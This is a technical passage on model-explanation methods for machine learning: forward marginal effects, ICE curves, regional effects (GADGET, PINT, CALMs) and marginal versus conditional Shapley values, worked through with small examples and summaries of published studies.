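| $x_6$ | about 0 | 0 |

For the true function, every FME of $x_4$ is exactly 1, so the average is the same whichever cases enter it. The 0.08 shortfall must therefore come from the fitted model. The features are independent, so correlation cannot be the cause. Both averages are 8% too small, as one would expect from a model whose training penalises steep functions, though the simulation does not isolate the cause. If the analyst keeps cases with $x_4$ above 0.9, they may also contribute, because the step takes them beyond the range of the training data.

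The average FME for $x_6$ is close to zero, but the individual FMEs scatter around zero, whereas for the true function they would all be zero. Because FMEs have additive recovery, terms that involve only the other features cannot cause this scatter, so the support vector machine has learned small terms that involve $x_6$.

### Averages and partial dependence

The average FME and a difference between two points on a PD curve both average changes in prediction, but the changes start from different places. For a step $h$ in $x_1$, they are

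$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[f(x_{i,1}+h, x_{i,2}) - f(x_{i,1}, x_{i,2})\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[f(x_1+h, x_{i,2}) - f(x_1, x_{i,2})\right].$$

In the average FME each case starts from its own value of $x_1$. In the PD difference, all cases start from the same value.

Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the two are equal if $f$ is linear in the features of interest. Their proof relies on an equation that, read literally, holds only if $f$ does not depend on those features, so it is better to derive the result directly. If $f = a(x_2) + b(x_2)\,x_1$, a step of $h$ in $x_1$ changes the prediction by $h\,b(x_2)$ from any starting point, and both averages equal $h$ times the mean of $b(x_2)$. The slope may vary with the remaining features, so the result holds for $x_1x_2$ when only $x_1$ moves. If both features move, the prediction changes by $h_1x_2 + h_2x_1 + h_1h_2$,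 which depends on the starting point, so the result no longer applies.

For a curved function, a single number cannot match every difference on the PD curve. In the running example, a step of 1 in $x_2$ changes the prediction by $2x_2+1$, which averages to 1. On the PD curve of $x_2$, the same step changes the height by $-3$ when it starts at $x_2=-2$ and by 3 when it starts at $x_2=1$. The average FME instead equals the mean of these PD differences over the values of $x_2$ in the data. This weaker relation holds whenever the feature enters additively. For true averages, it also holds whenever the features of interest are independent of the rest.

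Otherwise it can fail completely. Let $f = x_1^2x_2$, with the correlated normal features of the running example. The PD curve of $x_1$ is flat because $X_2$ has mean 0, so all its differences are zero. The FME of $x_1$ for a step of 1 is $(2x_1+1)x_2$, which averages to $2\times0.9 = 1.8$. The ALE curve of $x_1$, by contrast with the PD curve, has slope $1.8\,x_1^2$, which also averages to 1.8. More generally, for a smooth $f$ the average FME divided by the step approaches the average slope of the ALE curve as the step shrinks, because both average local effects over feature combinations that occur in the data.

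### The size of the step

Additive recovery holds for every step size $h$, but the sign of the FME can depend on $h$. For $x_2$ in the running example, the FME is $2x_2h + h^2$. Starting from $x_2=-0.5$, a step of 0.5 lowers the prediction by 0.25, a step of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a step of 2 raises it by 2.

Rescaling an FME to a different step size is therefore unsafe. In the bike data, a rise in humidity of one percentage point lowers the prediction by 19.9 rentals on average. Scaling this to a ten-point drop would give an increase of 199 rentals, but the FMEs for that drop average only 108. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend a step that is meaningful in context, such as 5 kilograms of body weight if smaller changes hardly affect a patient. If there is no such step, they suggest one unit or one standard deviation.

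They also propose a non-linearity measure, which shows whether one may interpolate within a step. It compares the predictions along the path from the start to the end with the straight line between the two end points:

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared deviation from the straight line}}{\text{mean squared deviation from the average prediction on the path}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the path is straight, and a negative value means that a constant would describe it better than the line does. As $x_2$ moves from 0.5 to 1.5 in the running example, the measure is 0.90, so half the step produces roughly half the change. From $-1$ to 1, the prediction falls by 1 and then rises again, so the measure is $-5$ even though the FME is zero.

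The measure has additive recovery, since adding a function of the remaining features shifts the path, the line and the average by the same amount. The flat-curve test cannot determine this because the measure is not linear in $f$. Scholbeck and colleagues write that adding $x_2$ affected the measure in their simulation, but under their definition it cannot. Multiplying by $x_2$ should not affect it either, unless $x_2$ is zero, because this scales both squared deviations by $x_2^2$.

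### Steps that leave the data

The starting point of an FME usually comes from the data, but the step may end in a region with no training data. Scholbeck and colleagues show this with a random forest trained on $y = x^2$ plus noise, for $x$ between $-5$ and 5. A step of 1 moves every case above 4 outside the training range. A forest predicts a constant beyond its last split, so the FME at 4.9 is close to zero, while the true change is 10.8.

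Safe steps are much shorter when features are correlated. The made-up fitted function from the previous section agrees with $x_1 + x_2^2$ near the diagonal, but is 0.5 too low where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 0.3. From the point $(0.5, 0.5)$, a step of 0.1 in $x_1$ gives the correct FME of 0.1. A step of 0.4 ends in the region where the function is too low and gives $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which has the wrong sign. Moving both features by 0.4 would stay on the diagonal and give the correct change, 0.96, but this is the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$, for which $x_2^2$ is not a foreign term.

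The check built into the R package would miss this problem because it flags a point only if some feature lies outside its observed range, and at $(0.9, 0.5)$ both features are well inside theirs. A stricter rule flags points outside the convex hull of the data. That works for a straight diagonal strip, but the hull can contain large empty areas if the data follow a curve. Scholbeck and colleagues also describe a test by Giles Hooker that flags a point if a uniform distribution has higher density there than the data do. In practice, this means training a classifier to tell real cases from uniformly scattered artificial ones. In high dimensions the artificial points leave much of the space empty, so the classifier may perform poorly.

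An analyst who finds such points can shorten the step or drop the cases. Dropping cases changes the population that the average describes. Löwe and colleagues drop 48 of 731 days when they raise the temperature by 5 °C. These are the hottest days, because only they can leave the observed range. When they also lower humidity and wind speed, they drop 117 days. So two average FMEs with different steps may differ partly because they describe different days.

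The average FME keeps its additive recovery if the rule for dropping cases uses only the data. The rule could instead use an uncertainty measure built into some models, such as how often the trees of a forest put two points in the same leaf. Adding a foreign term to the target and refitting could then change which cases remain, and therefore the average, even though each single FME still contains no foreign term.

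## Individual curves and regional effects

A forward marginal effect compares two predictions for one case. Plotting that case's prediction over the whole range of the feature gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced. For row $i$ and feature $x_1$, the curve is

$$f_i(x_1) = f(x_1, x_{i,2}).$$

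The row keeps its own $x_2$ while $x_1$ varies. The average of all these curves is the partial dependence (PD) curve.

A foreign term $B(x_2)$ adds $B(x_{i,2})$ to the curve of row $i$, which is constant along the curve but differs between rows. In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, the ICE curves for $x_1$ are parallel lines of slope 1, and the line for a row with $x_2=2$ lies 4 units above the line for a row with $x_2=0$. Each line on its own satisfies additive recovery, which allows a constant, but the spread between the lines comes entirely from the foreign term. The variance of the curves' values is 2 at every value of $x_1$, although $x_1$ has no interactions.

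Centring each curve separately removes these shifts. Goldstein and colleagues subtract the curve's value at a reference point $x^*$, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. One can also subtract the curve's own mean:

$$f(x_1,x_{i,2}) - f(x^*,x_{i,2}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(x_1,x_{i,2}) - E[f(X_1,x_{i,2})].$$

The term $B(x_{i,2})$ cancels in both versions. The main effect of $x_1$ is the same for every row, so two centred curves can differ only if $x_1$ interacts with another feature.

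The kind of centring affects where the curves differ. For $f=x_1x_2$, the curves centred at $x^*$ are $(x_1-x^*)\,x_{i,2}$. They all meet at $x^*$ and spread apart with distance from it, so their closeness near $x^*$ does not mean that the interaction is weak there. Plotting the slopes avoids this problem because curve $i$ has slope $x_{i,2}$ everywhere.

Goldstein and colleagues applied the plots to a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. In a model of the patients' symptoms after 15 weeks, the PD plot for treatment was flat. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between $-3$ and $+3$ points, a spread equal to almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

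To check whether such a pattern could arise by chance, they refit the model to artificial outcomes from an additive model, much as Friedman and Popescu do for the H-statistic. They then hide the real ICE plot among 19 plots made this way. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, that is evidence of an interaction at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to identify in the depression data.

### Local decomposability

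ICE curves can show that a feature interacts with other features, but not which ones. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces GADGET, a method that searches for regions of the data where the centred curves nearly coincide and draws one average curve per region.

This works only if the spread of the curves comes from interactions with the feature of interest. The paper makes this an axiom, called local decomposability. Let $h(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)})$ be the local effect of feature $j$ on row $i$ at the value $x_j$. It must depend only on the main effect of $x_j$ and on interactions that include $x_j$:

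$$h(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}) = g_j(x_j) + \sum_{W\subseteq -j,\;W\neq\emptyset} g_{W\cup j}(x_j, x_W^{(i)}).$$

The sum runs over all non-empty sets $W$ of other features.

The axiom amounts to additive recovery for every row, without the allowance for a constant. Adding a foreign term must leave each local effect unchanged, because constants that differ between rows would add to the spread. Any average of such local effects, even a conditional one, then has additive recovery. The converse is false, because PD has additive recovery but averages uncentred ICE curves, which violate the axiom.

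The paper proves the axiom for three kinds of local effect:

- **Mean-centred ICE curves**, the local effects behind PD, satisfy it because the foreign terms cancel as shown above.
- **Derivatives with respect to $x_j$**, the local effects behind accumulated local effects (ALE), satisfy it because a foreign term has derivative zero.
- **Shapley values**, which divide a prediction among the features, satisfy it if they use marginal averaging. The value for $x_j$ then contains its main effect, half of each two-feature interaction, a third of each three-feature interaction and so on.

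The axiom's formula does not literally fit ALE, which uses derivatives of the terms, or Shapley values, which give the terms different weights. The result that matters for GADGET still holds, because the main effect contributes the same amount to every row at a given $x_j$, so the spread across those rows comes only from interactions.

### How GADGET finds regions

The analyst chooses which features to explain and which features GADGET may split on. The algorithm then builds a decision tree:

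1. At each grid value of a feature, average the local effects over the rows and sum the squared deviations from this average. Add these sums over all grid values and all features being explained.
2. For every possible split feature and threshold, divide the rows in two and compute the same total for the two groups together.
3. Make the split with the smallest total, then repeat the search within each group.
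4. Stop at a maximum depth, when groups become too small, or when a split achieves less than a set fraction of the previous split's improvement. The paper recommends a depth of 3 to 6 and a fraction between 0.1 and 0.25.
5. In each final region, average the local effects into one curve per feature.

The paper's example is a function in which the sign of the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_3$:

$$f = \begin{cases} \;\;\,3x_1 + x_3 & \text{if } x_3 > 0,\\ -3x_1 + x_3 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

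The features are independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1, so the PD and ALE curves of $x_1$ are both flat. Four rows are enough to follow the calculation.

| $x_3$ | ICE at $x_1=0$ | ICE at $x_1=1$ | Centred ICE at $x_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −3.8 | −3 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −3.4 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3 |

At $x_1=1$, the centred values average zero and their squared deviations sum to 36. Splitting at $x_3=-0.6$ reduces the sum to 24, while splitting at $x_3=0$ reduces it to zero. GADGET therefore splits at zero and reports the curves $-3x_1$ and $3x_1$. The uncentred curves differ even at $x_1=0$, where the interaction is zero, because they contain the foreign term $x_3$.

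For a neural network trained on 500 simulated rows, GADGET, using PD, split the data at $x_3=-0.003$. The split removed 98.6% of the spread for $x_1$ and gave regional slopes of $-2.90$ and 2.93.

A split can also turn an interaction into a foreign term. Where $x_3$ is positive, the interaction reduces to $3x_1$, which no longer involves $x_3$ and only shifts the ICE curves for $x_3$ up or down. GADGET therefore has to centre the curves again within each region. Shapley values need recalculating for a similar reason. Without the recalculation, the regional slopes for $x_1$ are only $-1.5$ and $1.5$, because half of the interaction is still attributed to $x_3$.

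Smooth interactions are harder to remove by splitting. For $f = x_1x_2$ with $x_2$ uniform, splitting $x_2$ at its midpoint removes 75% of the spread for $x_1$, and dividing it into four equal regions removes 94%. The paper proves that the spread can reach zero if GADGET may split on every interacting feature, but for this function each region would have to contain a single value of $x_2$.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) fits smooth curves to the local effects instead of splitting. For $f = x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, the local effect of $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$. Within a narrow interval of $x_1$, plotting this local effect against $x_2$ gives a line of slope 0.5, which shows the form of the interaction directly. The method works less well when features are strongly correlated or when more than two features interact.

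### Regional effects under correlation

The GADGET paper repeated the example with the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ set to 0, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. Each of the 30 repetitions used 1,000 new rows and two models, a neural network and an additive model with the correct interaction built in. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET split on $x_3$ first. At 0.9, the results were as follows.

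| Model | ALE: $x_3$ split first | PD: $x_3$ split first | Shapley: $x_3$ split first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly specified additive model | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Neural network | 100% | 70% | 97% |

In the other runs, GADGET split on $x_1$. The network's prediction error on test data did not reveal the problem, since it was lowest at a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the two features have the same sign in about 89% of rows, and a function close to $3|x_1| + x_3$ would fit most of the data. The network's predictions are therefore unreliable where the signs differ, and ICE curves pass through those areas.

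Local decomposability holds for all three versions, so the misplaced splits do reflect interactions in the fitted network. But some of these interactions exist only where data are scarce, the same problem that affected the PD curves in the earlier simulations.

### Deciding which features interact

Splitting on every feature takes time and can produce regions based on noise. The paper therefore proposes a screening procedure called PINT. It shuffles the outcomes, refits the model and recomputes the spread of each feature's local effects, typically 100 or 200 times. A feature counts as interacting if its spread in the original model exceeds the 95th percentile of its spreads in the refitted models. Shuffling the outcomes preserves the correlations between features, so the comparison accounts for spurious interactions that correlation alone can produce.

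One test used $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, with $x_3$ a noisy copy of $x_2$ and a fourth feature, $x_4$, that had no effect. PINT never selected $x_3$ or $x_4$, and it selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every run except a few with ALE. Without the screening, GADGET also split on $x_3$ in all settings.

Shuffled outcomes contain no effects, whereas the artificial outcomes of Goldstein and colleagues keep the main effects. PINT's comparison is fair only if a model is no more likely to learn spurious interactions from the real outcomes than from shuffled ones. According to the paper, this should hold in most cases, but not all. For example, if the outcome depends on $x_1e^{x_2}$ and $x_3$ is almost equal to $e^{x_2}$, a model may learn the simpler product $x_1x_3$. PINT then selects $x_3$ in more than 5% of runs. This selection is wrong about the process that generated the data, but it may correctly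 describe the model.

The paper also applied both methods to a model that predicts the risk categories assigned to 3,373 defendants by COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. PINT selected all five features. GADGET split on age and then on the number of prior crimes, and these splits removed 86% of the spread. Predicted risk differed more by ethnicity and gender among defendants over 32 with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few than in the other two groups. The global curves showed only a slight average difference.

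### Why M plots do not fit

For an M plot, the natural local quantity is the prediction itself. In the running example, its variance at a given $x_1$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_2^2\mid X_1=x_1) = 0.07 + 0.62\,x_1^2.$$

At $x_1=2$ the spread is about 2.5, all of it from the foreign term. An algorithm that minimised this spread would split on $x_2$ and report separate regions for $x_1$, even though the effect of $x_1$ is the same everywhere.

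Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, handle the two sources of disagreement with separate criteria. Their example is

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normal with mean $x_3$ and variance 1. The centred PD curve of $x_4$ is $2x_4$. The M curve is $2x_4 + E[X_3\mid x_4]$, which works out as $2x_4 + \tanh(x_4)$. Splitting on $x_3$ makes the foreign term constant within each region, so both curves then have slope 2. To find such splits, GRANITE minimises the difference between the M and PD curves. To remove the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, it minimises the spread of ICE curves around the PD curve and splits on $x_2$.

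On bike-rental data, three levels of splits reduced the disagreement between the M and PD curves of a boosted-tree model to 11% of its original size. These splits divide the data into groups within which the features depend on each other less, and they give no information about interactions.

### Models built from regional curves

Regional curves usually describe an existing model. Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues (2023), in *Regionally Additive Models*, turned them into a model of its own, with one curve for each region of each feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) develops this idea into conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which predict

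$$\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j^{(r_j(x_{-j}))}(x_j).$$

The other features determine the region $r_j$, and this region selects the curve for $x_j$. GADGET uses one tree for all the features it explains, whereas a CALM has a separate tree for each feature.

Training starts with an accurate black-box model. The algorithm applies GADGET's measure of spread to centred ICE curves to propose a tree for each feature that appears to interact. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box, then fits the curves to the original data.

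On 24 data sets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than additive models with one curve per feature. They closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between those models and boosted trees in regression, and 31% in classification. A model with two-feature surfaces was more accurate than CALMs on 11 of the 24. In a user study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions correctly from CALM curves and 34% from a main-effect curve with heatmaps, although the order of the two was not randomised.

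A feature's curve may not show the full effect of changing that feature, because the change can also switch the curve of another feature. In the bike-rental model, the effects of temperature and year depend on whether the hour is before or after 6:30. Moving the hour across that point changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals beyond what the hour's own curve shows. The paper marks such points on the plots with dotted lines.

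The height of a curve can also include a foreign term. The hour has one curve for working days and another for days off, and the paper centres them jointly to preserve the gap between them. Suppose working days had 50 more rentals than days off at every hour. The model could put this difference into the curve for working day or into the gap between the two hour curves, and its predictions would be the same. The hour's stated contribution at 8 am, $+246$ rentals on working days and $-122$ on days off, therefore depends partly on how the fitting procedure divided such terms. The change from 8 to 10 am doesn't depend on that division, because it crosses no dotted line and any constant cancels. Over those two hours, predicted rentals fall by 353 on working days and rise by 134 on days off.

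## Shapley values

A Shapley value is the share of a single prediction attributed to one feature. Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying rule in 1953 to divide the payout of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction.

The rule needs a value function $v(u)$, which gives the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set $u$ are known. Suppose an analyst reveals a case's features one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of $x_j$ is the average change in $v$ when the analyst reveals $x_j$:

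$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{u\subseteq -j}\frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(u\cup j)-v(u)\right].$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $u$ come before $x_j$. With two features there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[v(1)-v(\emptyset)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(1,2)-v(2)\right].$$

The values of all features add up to $f(x)-E[f(X)]$.

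Most models cannot predict from an incomplete case, so $v$ has to average over the missing features. Marginal Shapley values use $v(u)=E[f(x_u,X_{-u})]$, and conditional Shapley values use $v(u)=E[f(x_u,X_{-u})\mid X_u=x_u]$. Other common names are "interventional" or "off-manifold" for the marginal version and "observational" or "on-manifold" for the conditional one.

### Why foreign terms cancel in the marginal version

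In the marginal version, adding a function $B$ of the features other than $x_j$ to $f$ does not change the Shapley value of $x_j$. Both $v(u)$ and $v(u\cup j)$ fix the same other features and average the rest over the same distribution, so $B$ has the same average in both. It therefore cancels from every difference in the formula, leaving no constant.

If $f=f_j(x_j)+B(x_{-j})$, each difference equals $f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(X_j)]$, whatever the set $u$. The weights sum to 1, so

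$$\phi_j(x)=f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(X_j)].$$

In the running example, $f=x_1+x_2^2$, the marginal values are therefore $x_1$ and $x_2^2-1$ at every correlation.

The cancellation is also exact in a finite sample if the software averages over the same rows for $v(u)$ and $v(u\cup j)$. It is no longer exact if the software uses a shortcut for decision trees that weights branches by their shares of training rows, as in Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) report in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the Tree SHAP algorithm favours features on which a tree splits early. For example, the earlier tree counts how many of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive. When both are positive, the prediction is 2 and the average is 1, so the marginal values are 0.5 each. With the shortcut, $x_1$ gets 0.68 and $x_2$ gets 0.32, and rebuilding the same function with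 $x_2$ at the root would swap the two numbers. Later versions of the software can compute true marginal values for trees.

### How interactions appear in a plot

With two features, the marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of two differences. The first, $v(1)-v(\emptyset)$, is the partial dependence (PD) curve of $x_1$ up to a constant. The second, $v(1,2)-v(2)$, is the mean-centred individual curve of the case. The PD curve leaves out the joint term of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the individual curve includes all of it, so the Shapley value includes half.

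For any number of features, one can extract the joint term of a set $S$ from the value function by adding and subtracting the values of its subsets:

$$g_S=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L),\qquad \phi_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{g_S}{|S|}.$$

Each joint term is thus split equally among its features. For $f=x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, both features get

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(x_1x_2-\rho).$$

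Analysts often plot a feature's Shapley values against the feature itself, with one point per case. If the feature enters the model additively, its marginal Shapley values lie exactly on its centred main effect. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, checked this with an additive model of travel data. The values from Kernel SHAP, a common approximation of marginal Shapley values, lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

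An interaction spreads the points vertically because cases with the same $x_1$ can differ in $x_2$. For the product at correlation 0.9, the points at $x_1=2$ have mean 1.35 and standard deviation 0.44. The spread comes only from terms that involve $x_1$, but the slope of the plot is hard to interpret. With $x_2$ fixed, raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the prediction by $x_2$, but half of that change is attributed to $\phi_1$ and half to $\phi_2$.

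A single Shapley value also cannot show whether it comes from a main effect or from interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg note that a feature can even have a Shapley value of zero when it takes part in several interactions with opposite signs.

### The conditional version on the running example

At correlation 0.9, the conditional value function of $x_1+x_2^2$ has

$$v(\emptyset)=1,\quad v(1)=x_1+0.19+0.81x_1^2,\quad v(2)=0.9x_2+x_2^2,\quad v(1,2)=x_1+x_2^2.$$

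The two-feature formula then gives

$$\phi_1=x_1+0.405(x_1^2-1)-0.45x_2.$$

Of the two extra terms, only the parabola violates additive recovery. It comes from $x_2^2$ and would disappear if that term were deleted from $f$. The term $-0.45x_2$ would remain, because it comes from the main effect of $x_1$. Once $x_2$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, so revealing $x_1$ adds only its difference from that value. This term therefore violates exact recovery but not additive recovery, even though it is a function of $x_2$ alone.

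| Case $(x_1,x_2)$ | $x_1$, marginal | $x_1$, conditional | $x_2$, marginal | $x_2$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | −2 | 0.115 | 3 | 0.885 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.405 | −1 | −0.595 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.315 | 3 | 2.685 |

In the first case, the low value of $x_1$ reduces the prediction by 2 relative to an average $x_1$, but its conditional value is slightly positive. A plot of the conditional values against $x_1$ would also have vertical spread, which an analyst could mistake for an interaction.

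Terms that do not contain a feature can reverse the direction of the effect attributed to it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example $f=100x_1+x_2$ with three equally likely cases, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Moving from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the prediction by 1, but the conditional value of $x_2$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9 because $x_2=0$ guarantees $x_1=1$ in these data, so $x_2$ gets credit for the large effect of $x_1$. The marginal value rises from −0.67 to 0.33, which matches the change in the prediction.

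### A feature the model does not use

Now let $f=b_1x_1$, with $x_2$ absent from the model but correlated with $x_1$. The conditional value function has $v(2)=b_1\rho x_2$, since $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$. This gives

$$\phi_1=b_1\left(x_1-\tfrac12\rho x_2\right),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\rho\, b_1x_2.$$

To summarise the importance of each feature over all cases, one can average the squared values:

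$$E[\phi_1^2]=\left(1-\tfrac34\rho^2\right)b_1^2,\qquad E[\phi_2^2]=\tfrac14\rho^2b_1^2.$$

At correlation 0.9, these are $0.39\,b_1^2$ for $x_1$ and $0.20\,b_1^2$ for $x_2$. Both approach $0.25\,b_1^2$ as the correlation approaches 1. Zhu and Apley, who give these formulas, consider this a severe drawback of the conditional version. The marginal version gives $b_1^2$ and 0, but computing it for a fitted model requires extrapolation.

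Conditional Shapley values also credit unused features in models fitted to real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting method kept three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the features to be explained, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell. Unlike marginal values, conditional values thus depend on which unused features an analyst lists.

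### The null-player axiom

These results are consistent with the null-player axiom, also known as Dummy, which both versions of Shapley values satisfy. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) states that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing, so if $v(u\cup j)=v(u)$ for every $u$, then $\phi_j=0$. The unused feature $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game, because knowing its value changes $v$ even though it does not change $f$.

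Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state the axiom in terms of the model: if changing $x_j$ never changes $f$, then $\phi_j$ must be zero. Marginal Shapley values satisfy this axiom, but conditional Shapley values do not. For a method that is linear in $f$, the axiom is the flat-curve test with the flat line fixed at zero, so it implies additive recovery.

This argument requires linearity, which Sundararajan and Najmi say the conditional version lacks. But the set of players changes in their example: they explain $x_2^2$ as a function of $x_2$ alone, $x_1$ as a function of $x_1$ alone, and the sum as a function of both. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 22.5 for $x_2^2$, 0 for $x_1$ and 13.25 for the sum. If both features are players in all three cases, the values are 11.25, 2 and 13.25, which do add up. For a fixed list of features and a fixed distribution, conditional averages are linear in $f$,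 and so are the Shapley values. The conditional version fails additive recovery only because it gives credit to features that the model does not use.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) uses a weaker axiom, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero only if the feature affects neither the model nor the density of the data. The paper's attributions add up to a difference in the product of prediction and density, rather than in prediction alone. A method can satisfy this axiom and still give credit to a feature that the model does not use but that affects the density, so the axiom does not guarantee additive recovery.

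### Recovering additive models

Every value function gives a way to write $f$ as a sum of terms $g_S$. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this correspondence is one-to-one for value functions that depend only on the known features and return $f(x)$ when all features are known. Choosing between marginal and conditional averaging therefore means choosing between decompositions, a choice that also arises in functional ANOVA.

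For the running example, the marginal decomposition is $1+x_1+(x_2^2-1)$. In the conditional one, the main effects are the centred M curves, and the joint term has to correct for what they count twice:

$$g_{12}=-0.81(x_1^2-1)-0.9x_2.$$

This term is not an interaction, because it is a sum of one-feature functions. It appears only because the features are correlated.

Bordt and von Luxburg also extend Shapley values to groups of features. Their $n$-Shapley values assign a number to every group of up to $n$ features, and the ordinary Shapley values are the case $n=1$. If $f$ contains no interaction of more than $n$ features, the marginal version recovers $f$ as a sum of terms that each involve at most $n$ features, however the features depend on each other. For $n=1$, this means that the marginal Shapley values exactly recover a generalized additive model, which sums one curve per feature.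 The conditional version has the same guarantee if the features are independent. Without independence, it fails even for $f=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ receives $(1+\rho/2)\,x_1-(\rho/2)\,x_2$.

In practice, high-order terms are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard function that consists of a single interaction. With too few samples, their estimates contained lower-order terms that the function does not have. More samples removed these terms when the interaction involved three features, but a precise estimate for seven features would have needed prohibitively many samples.

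*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies explanations by how they fill in missing features (with fixed baseline values, marginally or conditionally) and how much of each interaction they include. A pure effect, $v(j)-v(\emptyset)$, includes no interactions, a full effect includes them in full, and a Shapley value includes an equal share of each. All three are built from differences $v(u\cup j)-v(u)$, in which terms that don't involve $j$ cancel under baseline or marginal averaging. Additive recovery therefore depends only on how one fills in missing features.

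*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models that predict the time until an event such as death. It considers a feature that has no effect on the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary risk of the event) but depends on another feature whose effect changes over time. The first feature's marginal term is zero but its conditional term is not, so the conditional term can make a feature that the model ignores appear to have a time-varying effect.

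Additivity depends on the scale of the prediction. The standard Cox model is additive in the log-hazard but not in the hazard or the survival probability. On those two scales, terms that did not involve $x_1$ in the log-hazard become part of interactions with it, so additive recovery no longer excludes them from the explanation of $x_1$.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over the two versions goes back to SHAP, the method and software that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined the values conditionally but computed them marginally, assuming for simplicity that the features were independent.

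*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) keeps the definition and tries to improve the approximation. This requires a model of the conditional distribution, because with continuous features the data rarely contain two rows with the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if one conditions on exact matches anyway, each known feature singles out the case being explained, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever the model does. Aas and colleagues instead estimate the conditional distribution using a normal distribution, a more flexible Gaussian copula, or the data directly. In simulations, their Shapley values were more accurate than those that assume independence.

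Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the inputs entered into the program. The attributes may influence each other, but changing one input does not change the others. To find an input's effect on the output, one should therefore average over the other inputs without conditioning on that input.

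Their experiments favour the marginal version, but the comparison is circular. The experiments use linear models and take $\alpha_j(x_j-E[X_j])$ as the true contribution of a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$, which is its marginal Shapley value by definition. The simulations of Aas and colleagues have the opposite bias because they measure accuracy against conditional Shapley values, so neither set of experiments can show which target is better.

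One of Frye and colleagues' two arguments for the conditional version is that the marginal version extrapolates. They illustrate this with 10,000 simulated points, 1% of them outliers. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, while in an outlier the first five have the opposite value. A model detected the outliers perfectly, but a quarter of the marginal explanations did not give the five largest values to those five features when there was little noise, and two thirds did not when there was more. The marginal version had created artificial outliers by combining features from different points. Additive recovery does not prevent this problem, because whether a point is an outlier depends on how its features combine.

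Their other argument concerns functions that agree on the data. If $x_1=x_2$ in every case, $x_1+x_2^2$ and $x_2+x_1^2$ give the same predictions. Conditional values are the same for both functions, while marginal values assign the squared term to $x_2$ in the first and to $x_1$ in the second. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The overall marginal value for sex dropped to zero, but the conditional values stayed similar.

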